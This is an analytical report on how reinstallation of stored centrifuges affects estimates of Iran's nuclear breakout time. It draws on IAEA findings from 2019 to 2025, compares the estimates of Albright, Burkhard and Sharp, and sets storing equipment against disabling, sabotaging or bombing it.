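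Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also asked for assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential, after the United States offered a reward of up to $20 million for it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at that month's board meeting that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

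Meanwhile, the IAEA relies on commercial satellite images and other open sources. Early in 2026, these images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

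## How reinstallation enters the breakout estimate

Analysts estimating Iran's breakout time under the deal had to guess how many centrifuges Iran would reinstall from Hall B each month, and which models. A government racing for a bomb would use the roughly 13,000 machines stored there, but it could not start them all at once.

### Capacity, stock and installation rate

Breakout time depends on Iran's starting capacity, its starting stock of enriched uranium, and the installation rate, which is the capacity Iran adds each month.

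Let C be the capacity at the start, in SWU per month, and let r be the amount by which Iran raises that capacity each month. After t months its capacity is C + r·t, and the total work W that its centrifuges have done is:

W = C·t + r·t²/2

The term C·t is the work done by the centrifuges running from the start, and r·t²/2 is the work done by those Iran added later, which have run for half the time on average. Breakout is complete when W reaches the work needed for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, minus the work Iran has already put into its stock.

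For example, the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran kept could do about 5,000 SWU per year, so C is about 417. If Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s a month, or about 340 machines, r is about 28. After six months, the original machines would have done 2,500 SWU and the added ones only about 510.

If Iran instead adds six cascades a month, with machines six times as strong, r is 510. After six months, the added machines have done about 9,200 SWU, far more than the original machines have done.

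The growth term overtakes the starting term when t equals 2C/r, which is about 29 months at the slow rate and less than two months at the fast one. Most of the enrichment in a breakout therefore comes from the machines Iran keeps if the rate is slow, and from the machines it adds if the rate is fast.

If Iran starts with no centrifuges, the formula reduces to t = √(2W/r). Removing every machine therefore delays breakout by only a limited time, which depends on r. Because of the square root, doubling r shortens that time by only about 30 percent.

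The formula holds only while Iran has machines left to install. It also counts time from when the first added cascade is about to run, so it excludes any time spent preparing a hall.

### Twelve months or seven

The Institute for Science and International Security came close to the Obama administration's one-year estimate when it used the administration's assumptions, but it disputed one of them.

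In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), Albright and Burkhard estimated Iran's breakout time as of January 2016, when the deal took effect, for two cases. If Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, their calculator gave 12.4 months. The US Department of Energy used this case. If Iran also reinstalled its roughly 1,000 IR-2ms, the time fell to seven or eight months. They assumed that Iran could reinstall the IR-2ms as six cascades within three months, while also reinstalling two cascades of IR-1s a month. The Institute for Science and International Security had already published the seven-month figure in August 2016 and called the use of the IR-2ms "a likely development".

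So both sides expected Iran to reinstall stored centrifuges. They disagreed about the IR-2ms, which were fewer than a tenth of the stored machines but could add capacity much faster than the IR-1s. At about 3.6 SWU per year each, 1,000 IR-2ms would add about 3,600 SWU per year within three months. Iran would need more than ten months to add as much by installing two cascades of IR-1s a month.

The stored IR-1s mattered much less than their number suggests. At two cascades a month, Iran would have reinstalled only about 4,000 of the 12,000 in a year, so the other 8,000 had no effect on the 12-month estimate. Installation speed limited Iran's use of the IR-1s, whereas the number in store limited its use of the IR-2ms.

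Other assumptions besides reinstallation were also in dispute. According to *Uranium*, some outside experts thought Iran could shorten the one-year breakout estimate by "a few months or more". They expected Iran to use the stored centrifuges and also take other steps, such as getting more work out of each IR-1, rearranging its cascades and exceeding the 300-kilogram limit.

According to Albright and Burkhard, the deal's advocates did not discuss the IR-2m assumption in public. They say senior Energy Department officials, and later French officials, privately confirmed the assumption to one of them several times. Albright and Burkhard are on one side of the argument, but Brewer also describes an expectation that Iran would rely on its IR-1s.

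The IR-2ms would have shortened breakout later in any case. The institute estimated in 2016 that, under Iran's long-term plan, breakout time would fall to four months by the end of year 13. By then, the retrieved IR-2ms and others like them would be part of the capacity Iran had at the start of a breakout.

### Why officials discounted the IR-2m

Brewer argues that Iran had too little experience with advanced centrifuges to rely on them in a breakout. It had never run the six cascades of IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant. The argument is reasonable, because a breakout at a monitored plant has to be finished before it is detected and stopped, and a government that fills its halls with machines it has hardly used may run out of time when they fail.

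American officials also knew much less about how the advanced machines would perform. The advanced models had no public record comparable to the IR-1's. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that more than a decade of IAEA reports had established the IR-1's output fairly well. It adds that, according to a 2015 newspaper report, the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions on.

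The disagreement was partly about what an estimate is for. Brewer describes a judgement of what Iran would probably do. Albright and Burkhard wanted a "realistic minimum time", a worst case that was still credible. The minimum seems the better guide for a government that wants to know how much time it can count on. If the government plans for twelve months and Iran turns out to trust its IR-2m centrifuges, it will have four or five months less than it planned for.

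The officials' reason weakened once Iran began to breach the deal. Iran put an IR-2m cascade back into operation at the pilot plant early on, and by October 2021 it was running all six IR-2m cascades at the main plant. That month, Brewer wrote that analysts had reportedly concluded Iran was, or soon would be, confident enough in these machines to use them in a breakout. Iran would keep that confidence even if it put the machines back in storage.

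As a result, even if the talks on reviving the deal had led Iran to return the same machines to the same hall under the same seals, the estimated breakout time would still have been shorter than in 2016. *U.S. Sees Iran's Nuclear Program as Too Advanced to Restore Key Goal* (Norman, 2022) reported that American officials concluded in late 2021 that they could no longer re-create a 12-month breakout time. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, had expected this. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022), which argued that Iran should destroy its advanced machines or ship them abroad, put the new figure at 4.8 to 6.5 months.

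### The effect of the uranium stock

By February 2020, Albright and Burkhard put Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, within a range of 3.1 to 4.6. This estimate assumes that Iran would use its IR-2m centrifuges, which the original twelve-month estimate did not. With the same assumption, the estimate for 2016 is seven to eight months, so Iran's breaches had cut the time by about half.

Most of that cut probably came from Iran's uranium stock rather than its centrifuges. Iran's enrichment capacity had grown only modestly, mainly because about 1,000 IR-1s at Fordow were enriching again. Its stock of enriched uranium had grown from 300 kilograms to about 1,500, of which Albright and Burkhard counted some 1,100 as useful in a breakout. Much of it was also at 4.5 percent, so Iran had already done more of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

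Other estimates varied. The Arms Control Association gave a range of three to six months for June 2020. The reasons it lists for such differences include how fast Iran could install more centrifuges, how many would break, and how long Iran would take to adapt its cascades to higher enrichment.

A larger stock of low-enriched uranium shortens the time to the first bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium only up to a point. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for about eleven bombs, and Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 2.2 months for that period. The roughly ten bombs' worth beyond the first did not affect that figure, though it would have mattered a great deal for later bombs.

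### The "Coming Up Short" model

Iran's later record of installing centrifuges led to a newer calculation, which Matthew Sharp published in *Coming Up Short* (Sharp, 2026). It appeared in the spring of 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were discussing a deal under which Iran would stop enriching for some years and give up all its enriched uranium. Sharp asks whether even that deal would keep Iran as far from a bomb as the 2015 deal had. He calls his calculations "cartoonish", and their simplicity makes them easy to check.

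Sharp divides a breakout into two stages. Iran first makes 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram. It then uses about 1,000 SWU to turn this into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

Sharp starts from the terms of the 2015 deal, which give Iran 5,000 SWU per year of capacity and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. He assumes that Iran then reinstalls two cascades of old centrifuges a month. Iran would have the 1,000 kilograms it needs by the end of the seventh month, and the second stage would take a little under two months more, for a total of about nine months of processing. Sharp says that reconfiguring the cascades between the stages would bring the total closer to a year, though he admits to "some hand-waving" here.

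Next he changes only the assumptions about installation. Iran adds six cascades a month, a rate he takes from IAEA reports on 2025, and each machine produces about 6 SWU per year. Capacity then grows 18 times as fast. Iran has its 1,000 kilograms in just over three months, and the whole breakout takes four to five months.

Finally, Sharp assumes that Iran has no centrifuges or enriched uranium but can still install centrifuges at the faster rate. Breakout would then take six to seven months. Iran would start with far less than the 2015 deal left it, yet finish several months sooner than it would have under that deal. Sharp compares a nuclear deal to moving back the starting line of a race. Iran has become a much faster runner, and removing all its centrifuges and enriched uranium moves the line back as far as it can go.

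By Sharp's figures, enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,700 SWU from natural uranium, or about 4,300 if Iran starts with its 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The table gives the processing time in months. These times are shorter than Sharp's because they leave out reconfiguration and count new centrifuges as soon as Iran installs them, while he counts them from the following month.

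| What Iran starts with | Adding two cascades of old machines a month | Adding six cascades a month of machines six times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 SWU per year and 300 kg | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 SWU per year, no enriched uranium | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| No centrifuges, 300 kg | 17.4 | 4.1 |
| No centrifuges, no enriched uranium | 20.1 | 4.7 |

The delay gained by removing equipment depends heavily on how fast its owner can install more. Removing the 5,060 centrifuges that the deal left running would have added more than nine months to the breakout time at the slow reinstallation rate, but about three weeks at the fast rate. Removing the last 300 kilograms of uranium would have added about two months at the slow rate and less than three weeks at the fast one.

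By the same arithmetic, the stored IR-1s contributed little. Processing would have taken 10.3 months if Iran had used only its 5,060 working machines, compared with 8.1 months if it had also reinstalled two cascades a month.

It also separates the two ways Iran improved. Installing three times as many old machines a month would cut the 8.1 months to 6.3, while keeping to two cascades a month but using the stronger machines would cut them to 5.1. The better machines therefore account for somewhat more of the change than the faster installation. *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (Sharp and Swanson, 2026) makes the related point that bombing cannot erase what Iran has learned about making and running centrifuges.

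A high installation rate matters even more after the first bomb, because Iran would still be adding capacity. At the fast rate, it would have material for another bomb about two months later, even if it had to start again from natural uranium. Iran is unlikely to break out for a single bomb, so the time to the second may matter more than the time to the first.

### The assumption that the machines exist

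Sharp's most important caveat is that his model assumes Iran already has the centrifuges on hand. Starting with none installed and adding six cascades a month, Iran would install about 4,800 advanced machines over the 4.7 months in the table, and more over Sharp's own six to seven months. Iran kept up that rate in 2025, but it may have used some machines it had made earlier.

Nobody outside Iran knows how many uninstalled centrifuges it has now or how fast it could make more, and it may be short of raw materials. If the stock is gone, Iran can install centrifuges only as fast as it makes them, so r falls to the rate of production. In the case with no centrifuges and no uranium, processing would take nine months again only if production stayed below two cascades of the stronger machines a month. That is possible after two wars, but Sharp argues that negotiators would need to be very confident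 of it before basing a deal on it. He suggests that a deal should also cover stocks of uninstalled centrifuges and restore inspectors' ability to monitor production.

Doubts about whether Iran had hidden centrifuges predate the wars. Before the deal, Iran had installed six IR-2m cascades at the main plant and prepared places for twelve more. Albright and Burkhard thought it illogical that Iran would have stopped making the machines while it was preparing the places. They wrote in 2020 that it was still unknown how many of the roughly 3,000 planned IR-2ms Iran had produced. If Iran had made more than it declared, it could have installed more machines than those stored in Hall B.

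The model also leaves out the time it takes to prepare a site. In 2016 this hardly mattered, because Hall A at Natanz still had much of its equipment. After the 2025 bombing, Iran might have to repair a hall or fit out a new one before it could install anything, and each month of that work would add a month to the total.

Albright and Burkhard object more generally that simple calculations like Sharp's seriously underestimate breakout times for Iran, whose cascades work far less efficiently than ideal ones. They correct their own calculator with results from computer simulations. Sharp's times may therefore be too short. He claims only that his model is close enough to reality to compare one deal with another, and the comparison should hold as long as the error is similar in each case.

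Two other simplifications make Sharp's breakout estimates too long instead. He counts in months, which matters most when Iran is installing centrifuges quickly. He also assumes that Iran has given up all its uranium enriched to 20 or 60 percent. The IAEA assesses that Iran has enough highly enriched uranium for 10 bombs if enriched further, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*. If Iran kept that material, a few cascades could do the little enrichment that remained, so the speed at which Iran could refill an empty plant would hardly affect the time to a first bomb.

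## How fast Iran put centrifuges back, 2019 to 2025

Before 2019, anyone estimating Iran's breakout time had to guess how fast it would reinstall its centrifuges. From 2019 on, they could use the dates inspectors recorded for Iran's announcements and for when they found uranium entering the machines. The interval between the two ranged from one day to about eight months.

Most of that variation depends on where the machines were when Iran made the announcement. Iran had never removed some of them. It moved others between plants, took others out of storage, and had to manufacture the rest. News reports tended to describe all of this as Iran restarting or adding centrifuges, but only the machines from storage show how much storing centrifuges delayed Iran.

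### Machines Iran had never removed

Iran's first breaches needed no installation work. On 7 July 2019 it told the IAEA that the main Natanz plant would enrich to as much as 5 percent. Inspectors verified the next day that enrichment there had passed the 3.67 percent limit, according to 核物質管理センター's *2016年以降のイラン国内の3つの濃縮施設の活動状況等（詳述版）* (2021), a Japanese chronology of the agency's findings. Iran did this with the IR-1s that the deal had left running.

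In a letter of 5 November 2019, Iran asked inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. They saw that Iran had brought in a cylinder of uranium gas and connected it to two cascades of IR-1s, which the IAEA noted had been spinning since January 2016. Iran began enriching in them on 9 November, four days after the letter. It started two idle cascades on 25 November and the last two on 22 January 2020. The last two were meant for stable isotopes and lacked uranium pipework, which may explain why they came last, though Iran may also have been spacing out its steps. Iran had all 1,044 machines at Fordow enriching within eleven weeks, without needing any from the store.

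Raising the enrichment level further was also quick. The IAEA told its members on 1 January 2021 that Iran intended to enrich to 20 percent at Fordow. On 4 January, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had changed the connections between the six cascades and started enriching to that level. Iran announced enrichment to 60 percent on 13 April 2021 and began three days later, according to the United States Institute of Peace timeline *Biden & Iran*. Iran used cascades that were already running at the pilot plant.

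These steps shortened Iran's breakout time considerably by improving its uranium stock. They don't show how long it takes to reinstall centrifuges, and averaging them with the other cases would make the estimated reinstallation time much too short.

### Two cascades from storage in 2019

The best-documented case of Iran using the store is a small one. On 5 September 2019, President Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all the deal's limits on nuclear research and development. Three days later, Iran gave notice that it would reinstall the pipework on two lines at the pilot plant, for cascades of 164 IR-4s and 164 IR-2ms (IAEA, 2019). Inspectors found that preparations had already begun.

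On 25 September workers were still refitting the pipes, but the IAEA verified that they had started putting centrifuges back on both lines. Both cascades were complete by 21 October. By 30 October they were producing enriched uranium, 52 days after the notice and 55 days after Rouhani's announcement.

These were almost certainly the same machines Iran had removed under the deal. The IAEA described Iran as reinstalling them, and DW's *Iran expands uranium enrichment in new breach of nuke deal* (2019) identified them as the two removed cascades. Albright and Stricker (2019) state in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* that Iran withdrew them from storage.

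Albright and Stricker estimated that Iran's enrichment capacity rose that autumn from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU per year. The 328 machines in the two reinstalled cascades supplied about 1,150 of the extra 1,640 SWU, and the roughly 340 IR-1s that Iran had just restarted at Fordow supplied about 300. The stored machines therefore added almost four times as much capacity as those at Fordow, which drew more attention because the deal had banned uranium there.

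### The move underground in 2020

In a letter of 20 July 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it would move three cascades of advanced centrifuges from the pilot plant to the underground main plant. It then said it would leave those cascades in place and install equivalent ones at the main plant, but by November it had returned to its original plan to move them.

Inspectors' observations of the IR-2m cascade show how Iran spent the time. Iran first had to install pipework in the hall where the cascades would go, which it had done by 2 September. The IAEA found the cascade still enriching at the pilot plant on 31 August. On 27 September inspectors saw that Iran had dismantled it, and on 11 October they found it installed underground (IAEA report of November 2020). Iran therefore took at most 41 days to dismantle the cascade, move it across the site and reinstall it. It then took another 34 days to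 connect the cascade and begin feeding it with uranium, which the IAEA (2020) verified on 14 November.

The whole operation took 117 days from the letter, about twice as long as the 2019 reinstallation. Moving a working cascade should be easier than restoring a stored one, so the delay probably came more from the new pipework and Iran's changes of plan than from the machines.

The IR-4 cascade took 238 days. Iran began feeding it with uranium on 15 March 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post (2021). Most of its machines cannot have come from the pilot plant, although Iran had announced a move. In February 2021, the completed underground cascade had 174 IR-4s, while another 119 were still enriching on the old line. Iran had put only 164 IR-4s into storage in 2016, so at least about 130 of these 293 machines were probably new.

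### The IR-2m cascades of 2020 and 2021

Iran's largest use of the stored centrifuges began with a letter of 2 December 2020. The IAEA reported that Iran intended to install three more IR-2m cascades at the main plant, where one from the pilot plant was already running. On 15 February 2021 Iran gave notice of another two.

The first of the new cascades was enriching by 30 January, 59 days after the December letter. The second followed on 7 March, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Enriching Uranium With 'More Advanced Centrifuges' At Natanz* (2021). Inspectors verified the third on 31 March, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran adds advanced machines enriching underground at Natanz* (2021).

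On 31 March the IAEA found six IR-2m cascades installed, according to *Iran Adds Advanced Machines Enriching Underground at Natanz* (Murphy, 2021). Iran had therefore installed five of them in at most 119 days, or about 1.3 a month. On 21 April the agency verified that all six were in place, with up to 1,044 machines.

The work sped up. After 81 days Iran had finished two cascades and was installing the third. In the next 38 days it finished that one and installed two more, a rate of roughly two a month. It then installed a second IR-4 cascade, with up to 174 machines, in three weeks at most. Inspectors noted on 31 March that work on it had not begun and found it in place on 21 April, even though an explosion had badly damaged the plant in between.

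This rate of 1.3 cascades a month was slower than in Albright and Burkhard's pessimistic estimate, which assumed Iran would reinstall six IR-2m cascades within three months. At the actual rate, six would take about four and a half months. Iran was not in a hurry, so their assumption could still be right for a country that was.

Iran reinstalled its IR-2ms somewhat more slowly than it had removed them. It took out 1,008 in about 90 days in 2015 and 2016, or 11 a day, and put back about 870 at seven a day. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that Iran first installed six cascades of IR-2ms between February and August 2013, about one a month. Having the machines ready in the next hall saved Iran the time needed to make them, but it seems to have saved surprisingly little installation time compared with 2013.

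The second-to-last column of the table shows the number of days from Iran's first notice or announcement of each step to the date when uranium was entering the machines. For the 2019 cascades, the end date is when enriched uranium was coming out. Most of the end dates are inspection dates, so Iran may have started slightly earlier.

| Step | Notice | Enriching | Days | Where the machines were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
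| Natanz, above 3.67 percent | 7 July 2019 | 8 July 2019 | 1 | In place and running |
| Fordow, first two cascades | 5 November 2019 | 9 November 2019 | 4 | In place and spinning empty |
| Fordow, next two | 5 November 2019 | 25 November 2019 | 20 | In place, idle |
| Fordow, last two | 5 November 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 78 | In place, set aside for isotopes |
| Fordow, 20 percent | By 1 January 2021 | 4 January 2021 | 3 or more | In place and running |
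| Pilot plant, 60 percent | 13 April 2021 | 16 April 2021 | 3 | In place and running |
| Pilot plant, IR-2m and IR-4 cascades | 8 September 2019 | 30 October 2019 | 52 | In storage |
| Main plant, first new IR-2m cascade | 2 December 2020 | 30 January 2021 | 59 | Probably in storage |
| Main plant, second | 2 December 2020 | 7 March 2021 | 95 | Probably in storage |
| Main plant, third | 2 December 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 119 | Probably in storage |
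| Main plant, IR-2m cascade | 20 July 2020 | 14 November 2020 | 117 | At the pilot plant |
| Main plant, IR-4 cascade | 20 July 2020 | 15 March 2021 | 238 | Mostly new |

In the two cases where Iran drew on the store, or probably did, the first cascade was enriching in just under two months. Two cases are few, but they involved different plants and different years. The breakout formula in the previous section omits this delay, which would add to the time it gives.

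### Which machines came from Hall B

The IAEA never stated where the IR-2ms that Iran installed in 2020 and 2021 came from. It reported that Iran withdrew 104 IR-1s from storage in the summer of 2020, 20 that autumn and 97 the following winter to replace failed machines, but it gave no such figures for IR-2ms. It said only that all the centrifuges in storage had remained under continuous monitoring, which does not settle whether Iran had removed some while inspectors watched.

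The store had held enough IR-2ms to supply these cascades. Of its roughly 1,170 machines, 164 went back to the pilot plant in 2019. The five new cascades needed 870, and Iran added ten machines to the 164-machine cascade it moved underground. If all of these came from the store, about 126 would have been left in Hall B.

Iran would also have struggled to make that many new centrifuges. An explosion in July 2020 had destroyed its main assembly plant for advanced centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) estimates that production fell to several hundred machines a year. Making 870 in 119 days would have required a rate of about 2,700 a year. The survey adds that Iran may have had trouble buying restricted materials, especially for the IR-2m. It calls the IR-2m's return a "build-back" and the expansion of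 the IR-4 and IR-6 a "build-up". Brewer also writes that Iran "reinstalled" the six cascades it had before the deal. Most of the 870 very probably came from Hall B, though Iran could have mixed in some new machines, or old ones it had never declared.

Iran made much less use of the stored IR-1s. On 9 April 2021 it told the agency it planned to add six cascades, totalling 1,024 IR-1s, at the main plant (IAEA 2021). Two months earlier the agency had reported that Iran had made no new IR-1s to replace failed ones, so the added machines would almost certainly come from storage. By mid-November, seven months later, Iran had about 6,290 IR-1s installed at Natanz and Fordow, fewer than 200 more than the deal had left installed there.

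Iran eventually installed all six cascades. By February 2025 it had just over 7,200 IR-1s in place across its three plants, about 1,100 more than the deal had left at the two large ones. Not counting replacements, it had reinstalled fewer than a tenth of the 12,000 IR-1s in storage, because it had better centrifuges to work on. This supports the earlier finding that most of the stored machines did not matter to the breakout estimate.

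### How politics set the pace

Iran did not reinstall its centrifuges as fast as it could, because it was leaving time between steps for the other parties to respond. President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, and Iran announced exactly a year later that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments. The next steps came on 7 July, 5 September, 5 November and 5 January 2020, each 60 or 61 days after the last. Installation work does not naturally fall into equal two-month periods.

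On 5 January 2020 Iran declared that its programme was no longer subject to any operational restrictions. Ten months later it was still using no more than 5,060 IR-1s at the main plant, the deal's limit, and had only just installed the first IR-2m cascade there. For most of that year it left thousands of centrifuges in storage in the next hall, although by its own account it was free to reinstall them.

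The pace changed after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on 27 November 2020. USIP describes Iran's breaches until then as largely incremental and calibrated. Iran's parliament passed a law on 1 December demanding enrichment to 20 percent, and the letter about the three IR-2m cascades followed a day later. But Iran did not start enriching to 20 percent until 4 January 2021, though this step seems to have needed only a few days of work.

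Iranian officials said openly that they wanted something in return. In February 2021, as Iran prepared to restrict inspections, a foreign ministry spokesman said, "All these steps are reversible if the other party changes its path". A country using its centrifuges as a bargaining chip has reason to install them slowly and visibly, since each new cascade gives it another chance to bargain, whereas a country racing for a bomb has reason to install them quickly and in secret. Iran could therefore reinstall centrifuges at least as fast as it did, and perhaps much faster.

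The intervals can also understate how long the work took, because Iran may have begun before it gave notice. Preparations for the September 2019 reinstallation were already under way when Iran announced it. On the day in July 2020 when Iran announced the move underground, inspectors found the pipework for the three cascades already in Hall B, according to the IAEA (2020). By November 2019 Iran had also installed seven centrifuge models outside the seven the deal allowed it to use. The Institute for Science and International Security infers that Iran had secretly sped up its development work no later than May 2018, when the United States left the deal.

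Reinstallation could therefore have taken longer than 52 or 59 days, counted from the decision. Those figures instead measure how much warning other governments had if they relied on Iran's letters, which Iran probably wouldn't send in a real breakout.

The rates are more reliable than the intervals because inspectors counted cascades several times during the work. Even if Iran prepared before December 2020, it still installed three cascades, one of them already partly built, between 21 February and 31 March.

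### Growth to mid-2025

Iran took more than two years to rebuild the enrichment capacity it had dismantled. In November 2021, 28 months after Iran first breached the enrichment limits, its total capacity was still no higher than before the deal, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. But more of that capacity now came from advanced centrifuges. Iran had about 2,100 of them installed, and together they could do almost 1.5 times as much enrichment work as its 6,290 IR-1s.

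Over the next three years Iran went far beyond its old capacity. In their analysis of the IAEA's February 2025 report, Albright and colleagues counted about 20,600 centrifuges, 13,355 of them advanced. That total was only slightly more than the number installed before the deal, but they estimated the capacity at 58,800 SWU per year. In the summer of 2019 Iran had been using about 4,550 SWU per year of capacity.

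| Date | Advanced centrifuges installed | IR-2m cascades at the main plant |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Not given | 6 |
| September 2021 | 1,889 | 6 |
| November 2021 | 2,101 | Not given |
| February 2025 | 13,355 | 39 |

Iran added about 11,250 advanced centrifuges between November 2021 and February 2025, or roughly 290 a month. That is fewer than two cascades a month, about the rate Iran had reached with the stored IR-2ms in March 2021.

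Installation then accelerated. On 22 November 2024 Iran told the IAEA that it planned to install 18 more IR-4 cascades at the main plant, and by 19 February 2025 it had installed six of them. It also installed two IR-2m cascades and one IR-6 cascade in the same reporting period, which lasted a little over three months. The total of nine cascades works out to slightly under three a month. Albright and colleagues also give a number of new IR-2m centrifuges that would fill six cascades rather than two. If that number is correct, the rate was about four a month.

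Both figures are below the six cascades a month that Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short* takes from IAEA reports on 2025. Albright and colleagues list 118 full-size cascades for February 2025, and the IAEA counted 125 just before the bombing in June. If both counts used the same definition, Iran added only about two a month that spring. Iran may well have installed cascades at a rate of six a month for a few weeks, and a country racing for a bomb might sustain that rate, but Iran does not seem to have kept it up for a whole quarter.

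That winter's nine cascades added about 1,700 SWU per year of capacity each month, compared with about 6,100 in Sharp's fast case. Under the simple formula, a country starting with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would need about nine months to break out at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

Iran did not use every cascade it installed. In February 2025, 12 of the 39 IR-2m cascades at the main plant were idle, as were six of the 18 IR-4 cascades there and three of the ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow. About a quarter of Iran's installed capacity was idle. Iran may have been short of staff or equipment to start these cascades, or it may have preferred to hold them in reserve. In 2020 and 2021, Iran usually began feeding uranium into a cascade two to five weeks after inspectors first found it installed. If that still held, Iran could have started the idle cascades much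 faster than it could have installed the same number of machines.

### New machines and old ones

Iran achieved almost all of this growth by building new centrifuges. About 1,330 advanced centrifuges had gone into storage, so they made up at most a tenth of the 13,355 installed in February 2025. The main plant alone then held 6,786 IR-2ms, nearly six times as many as had ever been stored. Some of the additional centrifuges could have been older machines that Iran had kept hidden, but the IR-6s cannot have been, because Iran had only small numbers of them before the deal.

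Manufacturing capacity initially limited how fast Iran could add centrifuges. In the autumn of 2021, the institute expected Iran to install up to 1,280 more advanced centrifuges within months if it followed its announced plans, but doubted that its damaged workshops could supply them. One of those workshops, at Karaj, had reportedly made parts for at least 170 machines between August and mid-November. From then until February 2025, Iran installed an average of about 3,500 advanced centrifuges a year. Unless it had a large hidden stock, its production must have increased several times over. Inspectors could not track this increase because they had been unable to monitor the workshops since February 2021.

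Iran had no store of IR-6 centrifuges to draw on, and it installed them more slowly than the IR-2m. It announced an IR-6 cascade for the main plant at Natanz in July 2020 and two for Fordow in January 2021. Voûte and Lincy report that in August 2021 Iran had only begun installing the two at Fordow and had not started on the one at Natanz, 13 months after announcing it. By then all six IR-2m cascades were in place and five were enriching.

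The comparison is imperfect because sabotage had hit the factories that made new centrifuges, and Iran was keeping some of its IR-6s at the pilot plant to enrich to 60 percent. But it suggests that the stored centrifuges saved Iran many months in 2021. Four years later, with its factories working again, Iran could fill several cascades in three months without them. When replacements are hard to get, dismantled equipment is most valuable to its owner, and a deal that lets the owner keep it gives up the most delay in rebuilding.

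### What Iran learned

Iran also gained experience in these years that it had lacked in 2015. In November 2020 it first used IR-2ms to enrich uranium at the main plant, which Voûte and Lincy took as a sign that Iran was confident its advanced machines would work in production. A few months later Iran chose its IR-4s and IR-6s to enrich to 60 percent, although it had much more practice with the IR-1 and IR-2m.

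By November 2024 Iran was planning a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6s, about seven times the usual size. A centrifuge that crashes can wreck its neighbours in the cascade, so the plan depended on Iran being able to prevent this on a much larger scale. Albright and colleagues called the plan a show of "confidence, or overconfidence".

Albright and Stricker had warned in 2019 that Iran would not lose such experience, but they also thought its testing of so many models at once suggested that it was probably failing to develop a commercially viable one. Several might still work well enough for a weapons programme, where cost and breakdowns matter less. The machines' output supports part of this criticism. Iran claimed 10 SWU per year for the IR-6, but the institute estimated about 5.25 for one in a full cascade.

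Iran did not obviously get faster at installing cascades with experience. It installed two a month in early 2021, using stored machines, and averaged fewer than two a month from late 2021 to early 2025. The main gain was in the capacity of each cascade. The institute estimates that a cascade of 174 IR-6s does about 910 SWU per year, compared with at most 174 for the same number of IR-1s, so installing one IR-6 cascade adds at least as much capacity as installing five IR-1 cascades of the same size.

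## Storing, disabling and destroying equipment compared

Under the 2015 deal, Iran stored most of its surplus centrifuges intact. When it later took centrifuges out of storage, it had the first cascade enriching uranium in just under two months. Governments that want a longer delay can ask the owner to remove critical parts, fill the equipment with resin or concrete, or send it abroad. Some governments have instead sabotaged or bombed the equipment. The table gives a case of each, starting with the mildest.

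| Treatment | Case | Expected recovery time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on site | Iran's IR-2m centrifuges, 2016 | Three months for six cascades | Just under two months for the first cascade, about four for five |
| Disabled by removing parts | North Korea's plants at Yongbyon, 2007–08 | About a year | One plant restarted within days, the reactor in 2013 |
| Rotors removed, pipes filled with epoxy | One IR-1 cascade at Iran's pilot plant, 2016 | None given in the deal | No known restart |
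| Core vessel filled with concrete | Iran's Arak reactor, 2016 | At least a few years | Reactor still unfinished in 2025 |
| Shipped abroad | Libya's centrifuges, 2004 | None given | Never rebuilt |
| Sabotaged | Natanz, April 2021 | At least nine months | Nearly complete in four and a half months |
| Bombed | Iran's enrichment plants, June 2025 | A few months to "many years" | Unknown in late 2026 |

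Recovery time does not increase steadily down the table. Iran recovered from the 2021 explosion in about half the expected time because it had thousands of spare centrifuges in the next hall. The length of the delay depends at least as much on what the owner has left as on what happened to the equipment that was stored, disabled or destroyed.

### Resin and concrete

Paragraph 41 of Annex I, in the text published by the EEAS, set much stricter terms for one cascade of IR-1s at the pilot plant than for the stored machines. Iran could leave the centrifuges in place, but it had to take out their rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes that carried uranium in and out. It also had to remove the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling. The IAEA then had to verify that the cascade was inoperable.

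To restart this cascade, Iran would have had to replace the pipework, which would presumably take longer than reconnecting the pipes it had stored. But Iran had little reason to restart the cascade. Misztal and Ruhe estimate that an IR-6 does 5.8 times the work of an IR-1, so Iran could match a cascade of 164 IR-1s by installing about 28 IR-6s elsewhere.

The deal applied this treatment to only one cascade. Iran would have been very unlikely to accept it for the IR-2ms, which it planned to use again after ten years.

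At Arak, Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel in the reactor's core, and fill its openings with concrete. Under paragraph 3, the IAEA had to be able to verify that the vessel would not be usable "for a future nuclear application", a stricter test than any that applied to the stored centrifuges. Iran also had to put the fuel it had made for the original reactor under continuous monitoring.

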